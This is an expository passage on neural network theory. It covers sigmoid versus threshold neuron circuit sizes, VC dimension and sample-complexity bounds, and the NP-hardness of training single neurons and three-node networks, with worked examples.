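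Sigmoid neurons therefore differ from threshold neurons in what they can represent exactly and in how many neurons they need to approximate the rest. Kong and colleagues review how quickly the worst error falls when a threshold network with one hidden layer of p neurons approximates a function on a d-dimensional cube. For functions of bounded slope, the error falls at least as fast as p^(−1/d), up to a constant. Smoother functions have faster guaranteed rates, but only up to p^(−(d+1)/(2d)), however smooth the function is. Even with extra layers, the error can't fall below a constant times 1/p unless the function is constant, as the count of pieces along a line showed. By contrast, a fixed number of sigmoid neurons can approximate a given polynomial to any accuracy, because higher derivatives of s can supply higher powers in the same way as s″ supplies squares.

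### Fewer neurons on zeros and ones

When the inputs are zeros and ones, either kind of network can compute every function exactly, so the two can differ only in how large a network they need. A sigmoid network never has to be larger than a threshold network that computes the same function. With finitely many possible inputs, we can shift each threshold neuron's bias slightly so that no sum is exactly zero, then replace the threshold neurons with sigmoid neurons steep enough to reproduce every output. The number of neurons and layers stays the same.

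A sigmoid network can sometimes be much smaller than a threshold network that computes the same function. *On the computational power of sigmoid versus boolean threshold circuits* (Maass, Schnitger and Sontag, 1991) proves this for networks with one hidden layer, using the function that determines whether exactly one of two n-bit strings contains a majority of ones. Five sigmoid neurons, including the output, can compute this function for every n, while the number of threshold neurons needed grows with n.

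The network for opposite quadrants solves this problem if we reverse the signs of its four output weights. Let n be odd, let X be the number of ones in x minus n/2, and define Y the same way for y. Exactly one string has a majority of ones when XY < 0, which describes the other two quadrants. Sigmoid neurons have this advantage only in networks with one hidden layer. With a second hidden layer, two threshold neurons can compute the two majorities and a few more can compute their XOR.

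DasGupta and Schnitger (1996), in *Analog Versus Discrete Neural Networks*, compared smooth and threshold networks on a family of functions of two bit strings, one of length n and the other of length n². Each function tests whether the square of the number of ones in the first string is at most the number of ones in the second. Two smooth neurons can compute this for every n, while a threshold network of any depth needs at least a constant times log n neurons. In the smooth network, a hidden neuron outputs s(t + hk), where k is the number of ones in the first string and h is small. The output neuron also reads both strings directly and uses these connections to cancel the linear term in k, which leaves a multiple of k² to compare with the number of ones in the second string.

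Larger gains are possible if the weights can be of any size. The table counts neurons, leaving out constant factors:

| Function | Sigmoid neurons | Threshold neurons, any depth |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a square with a count | constant | log n |
| Selection: output the bit at a given position in a string of n bits | √n | at least n/log n |
| Inner product mod 2 of two strings of n bits | √(n log n) | at least n |

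*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* (November 2026) first proved the upper bound for the inner product. The result also separates sigmoid neurons from ReLU neurons, because computing the same function takes at least about n/log n ReLU neurons. For selection, ReLU networks can match the sigmoid's √n.

### How a sigmoid network computes the inner product

The construction encodes each string of bits as a single number and multiplies the two numbers. Suppose x = (1, 0, 1) and y = (1, 1, 1). As decimal numbers, x read from right to left is 101, and y read from left to right is 111. Their product is 11,211, and its middle digit, 2, is the inner product of the two strings. In general, the products xᵢyᵢ all contribute to the middle digit, and the products xᵢyⱼ with i ≠ j contribute to other digits. Nothing carries over if the base is larger than the number of positions.

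The network splits its n pairs of bits into k blocks, multiplies within each block using the four-neuron product, and adds the results. The middle digit of the total is the inner product of the full strings. Because the base is a power of 2, one binary digit of the total shows whether the inner product is odd. A chain of neurons reads the binary digits one at a time, with each neuron subtracting the digits already found to test the next. More blocks require more multiplications but shorten the chain, and the best balance is k ≈ √(n log n).

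For n = 10,000, this construction uses 1,852 neurons, with 1,460 for the 365 blocks and 392 for the chain. The earlier threshold network with two hidden layers uses 20,001. Threshold neurons can also extract binary digits, so the curvature matters only for the multiplication.

The network uses fewer neurons, but the chain makes it almost 400 layers deep. Other versions work at any depth that increases with n, however slowly, and still use fewer than n neurons, by a factor that grows with n. The weights are also too extreme for practical arithmetic. To make the products accurate enough, the proof for n = 10,000 scales the packed numbers down by a factor of more than 10³⁰⁰ before they enter the sigmoids, then scales the results back up.

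### Parity with few connections

A second new result needs only moderate weights. Parity requires more than linearly many connections in threshold networks of any fixed depth. A sigmoid network with two hidden layers needs only about 3n:

1. The first hidden layer has a single neuron, which reads all n inputs and outputs s(m/n), where m is the number of ones.
2. The second has n neurons, each connected only to that one neuron. The k-th is a steep sigmoid that outputs nearly 1 if m is at least k and nearly 0 otherwise.
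3. The output neuron adds the second layer's outputs with alternating signs, which gives nearly 1 if m is odd and nearly 0 if it is even.

For n = 100, a sigmoid neuron can encode all 101 possible counts of ones in a single number, whereas a threshold neuron can't pass on the count because it outputs only one bit. The first neuron's output rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as the number of ones, m, goes from 0 to 100, in steps of at least 0.0019. The weights into the second layer are 8,290, which is large enough for that layer to distinguish neighbouring counts. The network has 300 connections, compared with 10,100 if 100 threshold neurons each had to count the ones separately. With other signs at the output, the same network computes any function that depends only on the number of ones.

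This saving requires the second hidden layer. With only one hidden layer, and weights no larger than a fixed power of n, a sigmoid network needs at least about n²/(log n)² connections to compute parity, nearly as many as the obvious construction uses. The method does not save neurons, because with weights of that size both kinds of network need about √n neurons in two hidden layers to compute parity.

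Some lower bounds for threshold networks also hold for sigmoid networks. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* extends the n^1.5 bound of Kane and Williams for two hidden layers to sigmoid networks with moderate weights and a clear gap between the outputs for the two classes. The proof for threshold networks fixes most of the input bits at random, which makes many of the neurons constant. A sigmoid neuron such as s((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n²) never becomes constant this way, but it usually becomes very close to a polynomial of low degree. The sum of any number of such polynomials is also a polynomial of low degree, so there are still few enough small networks for the counting argument to work.

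As of November 2026, no one has proved that some explicit function needs more than linearly many connections in every sigmoid network of large constant depth, even when the networks must have moderate weights and a clear gap. Parity can't be such a function, because linearly many connections are enough to compute it.

### How weight size and output separation affect the comparison

The gap between a network's outputs on accepted and rejected inputs matters as much as the size of its weights. In this comparison, the output neuron is a sigmoid. The network has separation ε if there is a level τ such that its output is at most τ on every rejected input and above τ + ε on every accepted one. The separation is noticeable if it shrinks no faster than 1 over a fixed power of n.

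Maass and colleagues proved that at every fixed depth, polynomial-size sigmoid and threshold networks compute the same functions if the separation is noticeable and the weights are no larger than a fixed power of n. To turn a sigmoid network into a threshold network, we approximate each sigmoid with a staircase of threshold neurons. The moderate weights limit how much later layers can amplify the errors, and the separation keeps the remaining error from changing the output. Under these conditions, threshold networks with one hidden layer need exponential size to compute the inner product mod 2, so polynomial-size sigmoid networks with one hidden layer can't compute it either. Sigmoid networks can still be polynomially smaller for some functions, such as parity.

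Sigmoid networks with small weights are exponentially stronger than threshold networks with small weights if the separation can be arbitrarily small. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* shows that, with one hidden layer, whole-number weights of moderate size and biases between −1 and 1, these sigmoid networks compute the same functions, up to a polynomial factor in size, as threshold networks with small hidden weights and output weights of any size.

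One direction of the proof uses the fact that a hidden neuron with small whole-number weights can receive only polynomially many different sums, so a staircase of threshold neurons can reproduce its output exactly. For the other direction, the sigmoid network imitates large output weights with small ones by using pairs of neurons whose biases differ slightly and whose output weights are 1 and −1. Each pair contributes a tiny amount, roughly proportional to the difference between its biases. With suitable biases, these contributions add up to a scaled-down copy of any required weighted sum, so the output's separation is correspondingly small.

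Without limits on either weights or separation, much less is known. For threshold neurons with n binary inputs, whole-number weights of at most about n log n bits are always enough. A similar bound for sigmoids is harder to prove because a small change to one neuron's weights changes the values that all later neurons receive. With one hidden layer, replacing each weight w by e^(−w) turns the condition for each input into a polynomial inequality, much as it did for the rounded quadrant. A general theorem about such inequalities then shows that weights of size 2^(O(Nn log(Nn))) are enough for N hidden neurons.

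This substitution doesn't seem to work for networks with two or more hidden layers, and there is no known bound on the weights these networks may need. It is not even clear whether ordinary logic circuits of polynomial size can simulate polynomial-size sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights.

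## How many examples does learning such a region take?

So far, the regions were known and the weights followed from them. A learner has only a sample of labeled points and must find a classifier that also labels new points correctly. The number of examples it needs depends on how many different ways the available classifiers can label a finite set of points.

### PAC and agnostic learning

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard model in 1984. In it, the examples and future inputs come independently from the same unknown probability distribution. A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input.

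In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, all the labels come from a target classifier in a known class. For every distribution and every target in the class, the learner must produce a classifier with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for an unlucky sample. Agnostic learning does not assume a target, so the labels may be noisy or follow some other rule, and the learner only has to come within ε of the smallest error in the class.

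A proper learner must return a member of the class, while an improper learner may return any classifier. For example, if the target is an intersection of two half-spaces, an improper learner may return a large network. The choice between proper and improper learning matters mainly for running time, which later sections cover.

The simplest case is a class of finitely many classifiers. Suppose a classifier has error above ε. The chance that it labels N random examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). With M classifiers, the chance that any such bad one survives is at most M·e^(−εN). This is below δ once

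N > (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε.

If a learner is choosing among 1,000 classifiers, 116 examples are enough to get an error of at most 10% with 99% confidence, and the learner can return any classifier that fits them all.

Agnostic learning takes more examples, because the learner has to estimate error rates instead of ruling out classifiers that make a mistake. With 611 examples, the observed error rates of all 1,000 classifiers are within 0.1 of their true values, with 99% confidence. The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

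### VC dimension

This count fails even for a single neuron, because there are infinitely many half-spaces. But on a finite sample, many half-spaces give the same labels. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class has to shatter only one set of that size, and we can choose where the points lie.

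Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. They shatter the origin together with the n points at distance 1 along the axes. A half-space gives these points any desired labels if b is 1/2 or −1/2, according to the label of the origin, and each weight is 1 or −1, according to the label of the point on its axis. Half-spaces can't shatter n + 2 points, because any n + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, and no half-space can accept one group and reject the other. In the plane, XOR is such a split.

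We can also count the labellings in the space of weights. A neuron with two inputs has three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b, so it is a point in three-dimensional space. Each example x defines a plane w·x + b = 0 in that space, and the neuron's label for x depends on which side of the plane the neuron lies. The planes for N examples divide the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one labelling. All the planes pass through the origin, so there are at most N² − N + 2 cells. For four points the maximum is 14, which matches the number of logical functions of two inputs that one neuron can compute. For ten points it is 92, out of 1,024 possible labellings.

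Sauer's lemma extends this to every class. If the VC dimension is d, the class can label N points in at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

ways, the same formula as for the cells of N hyperplanes in d dimensions. For N > d the sum is at most (eN/d)ᵈ. The number of labellings can thus double with each new point only up to d points, and beyond that it grows like a power of N.

To use the lemma, we imagine a second sample of the same size. A classifier that fits the first sample but has a large error will probably make many mistakes on the second. Although the class is infinite, its classifiers can label the 2N points in at most (2eN/d)ᵈ ways. For each labelling, we pair the points and toss a coin to decide which point of each pair belongs to the first sample. If the labelling contains r mistakes, the probability that they are all in the second sample is at most 2^(−r).

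Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the resulting sample sizes. Up to a constant factor, PAC learning needs at most

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, and agnostic learning needs at most the same expression with ε² in the denominator.

No learner, proper or improper, can succeed with far fewer examples. Suppose one point in a shattered set of d points has probability 1 − 8ε, and the others share the remaining 8ε equally. With fewer than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, the learner sees on average at most a quarter of these rarer points. If the target's labels are random, it can only guess the labels of the points it hasn't seen, so its expected error is at least 8ε · 3/4 · 1/2 = 3ε. Therefore, if a class has infinite VC dimension, no sample size works for every distribution. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension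 is finite. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for agnostic learnability.

### Intersections of half-spaces

In the plane, an intersection of k half-planes is a convex polygon with at most k sides, possibly unbounded, and the VC dimension of the class of such regions is exactly 2k + 1. For the lower bound, place 2k + 1 points on a circle. Whatever the labels, the rejected points form at most k unbroken runs, and each run can be cut off with one half-plane. For the upper bound, take any 2k + 2 points. If one of them lies in the convex hull of the others, a convex region that accepts the others must accept it too. Otherwise the points are the corners of a convex polygon, and if the labels alternate around it, each of the k + 1 rejected corners needs its own half-plane.

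In n dimensions, a half-space can label m points in at most (em/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹ ways. The labellings from k half-spaces determine the labelling from their intersection, so intersections of k half-spaces can label the points in at most (em/(n + 1))^(k(n+1)) ways. Shattering the points requires all 2ᵐ labellings, which limits m to order nk log k. Mónika Csikós, Nabil Mustafa and Andrey Kupavskii proved in 2019 that the logarithm is necessary in four or more dimensions.

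### Threshold networks

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied the same multiplication to whole networks. Fix m input points and go through the neurons in order, starting with the first hidden layer:

1. A neuron with d parameters, counting its bias, can label the m points in at most (em/d)ᵈ ways.
2. Once the outputs of a layer are fixed for all m points, the next layer receives m fixed codes, and the same bound applies to each of its neurons.
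3. The product over all N neurons, with W weights and biases in total, is at most (Nem/W)ᵂ.

At m = 2W log₂(eN) this product is already smaller than 2ᵐ, so the VC dimension is less than

2W log₂(eN).

In terms of the number of weights alone, this is order W log W.

They also constructed large shattered sets for networks with one hidden layer. Take kn points in n dimensions, with k even and no n + 1 of the points on a common hyperplane. However the points are split into two classes, at least one class has at most kn/2 points. We can divide that class into k/2 groups of at most n, put a hyperplane through each group, and thicken it into a slab too thin to contain any other point. Each slab uses two hidden neurons, both of which fire inside it and only one of which fires outside. The output neuron can therefore separate the classes by testing whether more than k/2 hidden neurons fire. A network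 with k hidden neurons thus shatters kn points, which is close to its number of weights when n and k are large. Other constructions with W weights reach a VC dimension of order W log W, so the VC dimension can grow faster than the number of weights.

The network for the two triangles, in its version with two hidden layers, has 5 · 3 = 15 weights and biases in the first hidden layer, 2 · 6 = 12 in the second and 3 at the output. With W = 30 and N = 8, the bound is

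2 · 30 · log₂(8e) ≈ 267.

This concerns the whole class of networks with that layout, not the one setting of the weights that accepts the triangles.

Counting cells gives a better bound. Five lines cut the plane into at most 16 cells, and the later layers give all points in a cell the same label. The five first-layer neurons can label m points in at most (m² − m + 2)⁵ ways, and the later layers turn each of these into at most 2¹⁶ final labellings. For m = 79 the product is below 2⁷⁹, so the VC dimension is at most 78. It is at least 11, because the network can accept any convex pentagon, and the class of convex pentagons has VC dimension 11.

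### What the guarantee costs

Baum and Haussler turned their count into a number of examples. If a network labels at least a share 1 − ε/2 of the sample correctly, and the sample has at least

(32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

examples, the network's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W). They assume nothing about how the labels arise. For the two-triangle layout and an error of 10%, this requires about 75,000 examples. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was certainly too large, and suggested W/ε as a more realistic guess, which gives 300. That agrees with a rule of thumb of Bernard Widrow's: ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy.

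Baum and Haussler proved that any algorithm for learning fully connected networks with one hidden layer needs at least order W/ε examples in the worst case. The upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor and a large constant factor.

Removing connections during training reduces the number of examples needed almost as much as knowing in advance which ones to leave out. If only W weights and biases remain in a network that started with E connections, the same guarantee holds with an extra factor of E inside the logarithm.

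### Depth adds little without skip connections

The argument about cells works at any depth. Kong and colleagues state two upper bounds for threshold networks with L hidden layers of p neurons each and d inputs. Up to constants, the VC dimension is at most the smaller of

Lp² log(Lp) and pᵈ.

The first expression counts weights. The second counts cells, for a fixed number of inputs, and does not depend on L.

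A network on the plane with 50 hidden layers of ten neurons each has 5,431 weights and biases, and Baum and Haussler's formula bounds its VC dimension at about 113,000. But the first layer's ten lines make at most 56 cells, so the argument used for the two triangles gives a much smaller bound of 210.

Skip connections feed the original input to later layers, which can then add new boundaries inside the cells. This removes the limit. Kong and colleagues prove that with at least one such connection per layer, the VC dimension is at least a constant times Lp², provided that L and p are large enough and neither is extremely small compared with the other. The upper bound, 30Lp² log₂(Lp), is larger only by a constant and a logarithmic factor. The extra connections make up a negligible share of the weights.

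### Sigmoid networks

The count for threshold networks relies on each neuron passing on only zeros and ones. A sigmoid neuron's outputs on m points can take infinitely many combinations of values, so there is nothing to multiply from layer to layer. In 1993 Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag used a deep theorem of mathematical logic to prove that the VC dimension of sigmoid networks is finite at all. Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, then gave the first polynomial bound. For a network with W weights and k neurons, it is of order

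W²k².

Their proof also uses the space of weights. Each example divides this space according to whether the network accepts or rejects it, but the boundary is now a curved surface. Limiting the number of pieces requires a limit on how many separate components an intersection of such surfaces can have. For surfaces defined by polynomials and q exponentials, a theorem of Askold Khovanskii gives a limit whose main factor is 2^(q(q−1)/2). The weight space has W dimensions, so up to W surfaces can meet in one intersection. Each surface involves an exponential for every neuron, so q is about kW. The limit on the VC dimension is roughly twice the logarithm of the limit on components, which gives a leading term of (kW)². For the two-triangle layout with sigmoid neurons, this term is 57,600, compared with 267 for threshold neurons.

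A steep sigmoid network can reproduce any threshold network on a finite set of points, so every lower bound on the VC dimension of threshold networks also holds for sigmoid networks. Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag proved a much larger lower bound by showing that some sigmoid networks with W weights have VC dimension of order W². Their construction stores labels in the digits of the weights. The inputs are the n² pairs (i, j) of whole numbers between 1 and n, and n of the weights have n binary digits each. Given (i, j), the network outputs the jth digit of the ith weight as the label, so changing these weights can produce every labelling of the n² pairs. The network has only order n weights in total, but its depth must grow with n because it reads the digits one after another.

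In *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks*, Karpinski and Macintyre discuss why their method does not give a bound of W log W, as for threshold networks. Koiran and Sontag showed that such a bound is false for sigmoid networks of unrestricted depth. The best possible bound lies between W² and W²k², and the latter can be as large as W⁴ because k, the number of neurons, can be nearly as large as W, the number of weights.

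For one hidden layer the gap is wider, as a summary by Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, makes clear:

| Sigmoid network with W weights and k neurons | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any depth, real inputs | W² | W²k² |
| One hidden layer, real inputs | W log W | W²k² |
| One hidden layer, whole-number inputs of limited size | W | W, up to logarithmic factors |

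The last row is nearly tight because, with whole-number inputs, substituting exponentials for the weights turns the condition for each example into a polynomial inequality, as in the earlier bound on the size of the weights. The polynomial's degree grows with the size of the inputs and the width of the network, but the bound depends on the degree only logarithmically.

The uncertainty about sigmoid networks also limits what is known about how many neurons they need. The selection function, for example, takes an n-bit string and a position and returns the bit at that position. If we fix the string in a network that computes this function and vary only the position, the bits of the string only shift the biases. Since the string can be anything, a network with s neurons shatters the n positions when only its s biases are adjustable. For threshold neurons, the multiplication argument limits n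 to order s log s, which gives the earlier lower bound on s of order n/log n. For sigmoid neurons, the bound of Karpinski and Macintyre limits n only to order s⁴, so s must be at least of order n^(1/4).

This lower bound is far below the √n neurons that the best known network uses, and nobody has closed the gap for networks of unrestricted depth. For networks with one hidden layer, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* (2026) raises the lower bound to order n/log n.

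### Why smoothness alone guarantees nothing

A class with a single parameter can have infinite VC dimension. The classifier that accepts x when

sin(ax) > 0

has only the parameter a, yet it shatters the points 1, 2, 4, 8, … up to any length. Write the desired labels as binary digits, 0 for yes and 1 for no, add a final 1, and let a be 2π times the resulting binary fraction. For the labels yes, no, no, yes, the fraction is 0.01101 in binary, or 13/32, and a = 13π/16. The sine is then positive at 1, negative at 2 and 4, and positive at 8. Doubling x moves the binary point one place to the right, and the sine's sign depends only on the first digit after the point.

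The sine goes up and down forever, so it might seem enough to require that a neuron's output rise steadily from 0 to 1. It is not. Karpinski and Macintyre refer to a 1992 result of Sontag's, which shows that even increasing analytic units can have infinite VC dimension. One such unit is

φ(t) = 1/2 + (arctan t)/π + cos t/(10(1 + t²)).

The wave in the last term is too small to make the function fall anywhere, and a graph of φ looks like an ordinary sigmoid. But adding φ(t) and φ(−t) cancels the arctangent and leaves

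1 + cos t/(5(1 + t²)).

Therefore, if a network with two hidden neurons fires when φ(ax) + φ(−ax) > 1, it accepts x exactly when cos(ax) > 0. The same method as for the sine, but with digits in base 4, shows that such networks shatter the points 1, 4, 16 and so on as a varies.

The standard sigmoid avoids this because it satisfies the differential equation s′ = s(1 − s), so Khovanskii's theorems cover it. Networks of such functions can't produce unlimited oscillation from a fixed number of parameters, and neither can classes defined by polynomials. Pardo and Sebastián (2025), in *Erzeugungsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with Rational Activation Function*, study families of classifiers defined by polynomial equations and their negations over an algebraically closed field, such as the complex numbers. They prove that the VC dimension of such a family is at most the dimension of its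 parameter space, up to logarithmic factors that depend on the degrees.

### Large trained networks

These bounds are of little use for many modern networks, which have more weights than training examples. A guarantee based on VC dimension usually needs at least as many examples as weights, and with fewer examples it allows an error of 100%. Yet these networks often classify new inputs well.

Zhao describes an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks on real inputs with random labels. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new examples was no better than chance. With the true labels, the same kinds of network fit the data and also do well on new examples. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples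 is the same in both cases. Since it must hold for the random labels, it can't guarantee good accuracy on new examples when the labels are true.

More informative bounds use something about the trained network or the data. Some use the size of the weights or the steepness of the network instead of its VC dimension. PAC-Bayes bounds measure how far training has moved from a starting point. They compare a probability distribution P over classifiers, chosen before seeing the data, with a distribution Q chosen afterwards. In one version, with N examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of classifiers drawn from Q is at most

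2 · (their average error on the sample) + 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/N.

The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on classifiers to which P gives low probability. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. Bounds of this type have given meaningful guarantees for networks with more weights than training examples, on tasks about the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They can show after training that a particular network will generalise, but they don't explain why gradient descent finds such a network among the many that fit the same data.

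## How hard is it to fit a threshold network to given data?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that a learner has found a classifier with few errors on its sample, but they don't bound how long the search takes. In the training problem, we are given N labelled points in n dimensions and a fixed arrangement of neurons, and we must find weights and biases that make the network mislabel as few points as possible. The simplest version is to decide whether any choice of weights and biases labels every point correctly.

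Fast algorithms can fit a single neuron to points that a hyperplane can separate. If the points are not separable, or if the network has two hidden neurons, the problem is NP-hard.

### The perceptron rule

The oldest method is the rule for training Rosenblatt's perceptron. To state it briefly, give every point an extra coordinate equal to 1, so that the bias becomes an ordinary weight. Write x for the extended point, w for the extended weights, and y for the label, which is 1 for accepted points and −1 for rejected ones. Start with all weights at zero and go through the examples again and again. Whenever the neuron mislabels an example, replace w with

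w + yx.

This moves the sum for that example in the right direction, although it may cause other examples to be misclassified. The rule stops when a full pass through the examples produces no mistakes.

Albert Novikoff published the standard proof that the rule stops in 1962. Suppose that every extended point has length at most R, and that some weight vector u of length 1 separates the examples with margin γ, meaning that y(u·x) ≥ γ for all of them. Then the rule makes at most

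(R/γ)²

corrections. The proof follows two quantities:

1. Each correction adds y(u·x) to u·w. After k corrections, u·w is therefore at least kγ.
2. Each correction changes the squared length of w to ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is zero or negative, because the neuron mislabelled x. The squared length therefore grows by at most R² each time, and after k corrections the length is at most R√k.

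Since u has length 1, u·w can't exceed the length of w. So kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

As an example, take the AND of two inputs, with the examples in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1):

| Pass | Corrections | Weights afterwards | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1, 2 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1, 2 | −2 |

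The resulting neuron fires when x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 > 0. The rule made ten corrections. The best separator, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, has a margin of 1/√17 when scaled to length 1. The longest extended point has length √3, so the bound on the number of corrections is 3 · 17 = 51.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of points or dimensions, but it is large when the margin is small. If the inputs are zeros and ones, each correction changes every weight by at most 1. For some samples of only about n such points, any whole-number weights that separate them must grow exponentially with n, so the rule needs exponentially many corrections. If no hyperplane separates the points, the rule never stops.

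### One neuron as a linear program

Linear programming avoids the dependence on the margin. The unknowns are the weights and the bias, and each example gives one inequality:

- w·x + b ≥ 1 for each accepted point
- w·x + b ≤ −1 for each rejected point

Using 1 and −1 instead of 0 loses no generality. If a hyperplane separates finitely many points, we can shift it slightly so that none of them lies on it, then scale up the weights and bias until every inequality holds. Fitting one neuron therefore means solving N linear inequalities in n + 1 unknowns.

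Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that linear programming has had a weakly polynomial algorithm since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. The number of arithmetic operations in such an algorithm can grow with the number of digits in the data, whereas a strongly polynomial algorithm has a polynomial bound that depends only on the numbers of inequalities and unknowns. Whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists was among the main open problems in optimisation until OpenAI released one on 24 November 2026, together with several other results that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. One neuron can therefore be fitted to separable data in a number of operations bounded by a polynomial in N and n alone.

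### One neuron on inseparable data

If no hyperplane separates the points, every half-space misclassifies some of them. Finding the half-space with the fewest errors is NP-hard when the dimension can grow with the data. Khalife and colleagues cite a 1995 proof of this by Klaus-Uwe Höffgen, Hans-Ulrich Simon and Kevin Van Horn.

A short argument of this kind uses the vertex cover problem. A graph consists of n vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges, and a vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard. Given a graph, create these examples in n dimensions:

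- the origin, labelled "accept" and repeated n times
- for each vertex i, the point with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, labelled "reject"
- for each edge, the point with a 1 in the positions of its two ends, labelled "accept"

Any vertex cover gives a neuron that misclassifies only the vertices in the cover. The neuron has bias 1/2, and its weights are 1 for vertices in the cover and −1 for the others. The sum at an edge's point is at least 1 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/2, because at least one end of the edge is in the cover.

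Conversely, suppose a neuron accepts the origin, so that b > 0. If it rejects both ends of an edge, then wᵢ and wⱼ are both at most −b. The sum at the edge's point is then at most −2b + b = −b, so the neuron rejects that point too. For each edge, the neuron therefore makes at least one error, either at an end or at the edge's own point. The wrongly accepted vertices, together with one end of each misclassified edge, form a vertex cover no larger than the number of errors. Rejecting the origin causes n errors, which is more than the size of the smallest cover. The smallest number of errors therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover, so a fast algorithm for finding the neuron with the fewest errors would also solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

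The origin has to be repeated. A triangle's smallest cover has two vertices, but if the data contained just one copy of the origin, the neuron x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5 would make only one error.

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no fast algorithm. Lance Fortnow still describes P versus NP as an open question in his Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026).

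### Two hidden neurons

Even deciding whether a network with two hidden neurons can fit the data perfectly is hard. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, by Blum and Rivest, proves that this problem is NP-complete for a network with n binary inputs, two hidden threshold neurons and a threshold output. NP-complete means that the problem is NP-hard and that a proposed solution is quick to check. Stephen Judd had already proved NP-completeness for the general case, in which the network is part of the problem's input, even if the network only has to label two thirds of the examples correctly. But the networks in his proof grow with the number of inputs and have irregular connections, whereas Blum and Rivest's is about as simple as a network with a hidden layer can be.

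They start from a problem called set splitting. Given a finite set S and a list of its subsets, can we divide S into two parts so that none of the listed subsets lies entirely in one part? They turn the elements and subsets into examples much like those for vertex cover:

- the origin is accepted
- for each element i, the point with a single 1 in position i is rejected
- for each listed subset, the point with 1s in the positions of its elements is accepted

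Suppose first that the output neuron computes the AND of the two hidden neurons. If a valid split exists, each hidden neuron corresponds to one part, with bias 1/2, weight −1 on the elements of that part and weight n on all the others. It therefore rejects exactly the elements of its part. It accepts every subset's point because each subset has at least one element outside the part, whose weight n outweighs all the −1s.

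Blum and Rivest's own example has three elements and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. One valid split has {2} as its first part and {1, 3} as its second. The hidden neurons then have weights (3, −1, 3) and (−1, 3, −1):

| Point | Label | First neuron's sum | Second neuron's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | accept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 110 | accept | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 011 | accept | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | reject | 3.5 | −0.5 |
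| 010 | reject | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 001 | reject | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Conversely, suppose two neurons and an AND fit the examples. Put each element in the first part if the first neuron rejects its point, and in the second part otherwise. Both neurons accept the origin, so their biases are positive. If all the elements of a listed subset were in the same part, one neuron, with bias b, would reject all their points, so each element would have a weight of at most −b. The sum at the subset's point would then be at most b − b = 0, and the neuron would reject a point that the network has to accept. So the split is valid.

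However, the output neuron could ignore one hidden neuron or compute an OR instead of an AND. An OR would put all the rejected points, rather than the accepted ones, in one quadrant. To rule out both, Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six examples in which all the original inputs are 0. The new inputs are 101 and 011 for the accepted examples, and 100, 010, 001 and 111 for the rejected ones. The origin serves as a third accepted point, 000.

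The six examples work because any two of these accepted points have the same midpoint as two of the rejected points:

- 101 and 011 have the same midpoint as 001 and 111
- 000 and 101 have the same midpoint as 100 and 001
- 000 and 011 have the same midpoint as 010 and 001

A half-space that contains all the rejected points therefore can't exclude two of the accepted ones. Excluding all three accepted points takes at least three half-spaces, and the network has only two. So the output neuron must compute the intersection of two half-spaces, each one side of a hidden neuron's boundary. The AND solution extends to the new examples if one hidden neuron gives the new inputs weights of (1, 1, −1) and the other gives them weights of (−1, −1, 1).

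The problem is also NP-complete with more hidden neurons, up to any fixed power of n, if the output must be their AND. With two hidden neurons, it stays hard even if the two must have the same weights and can differ only in their thresholds. Blum and Rivest left open the case of sigmoid neurons, which is covered in the section on gradient training.

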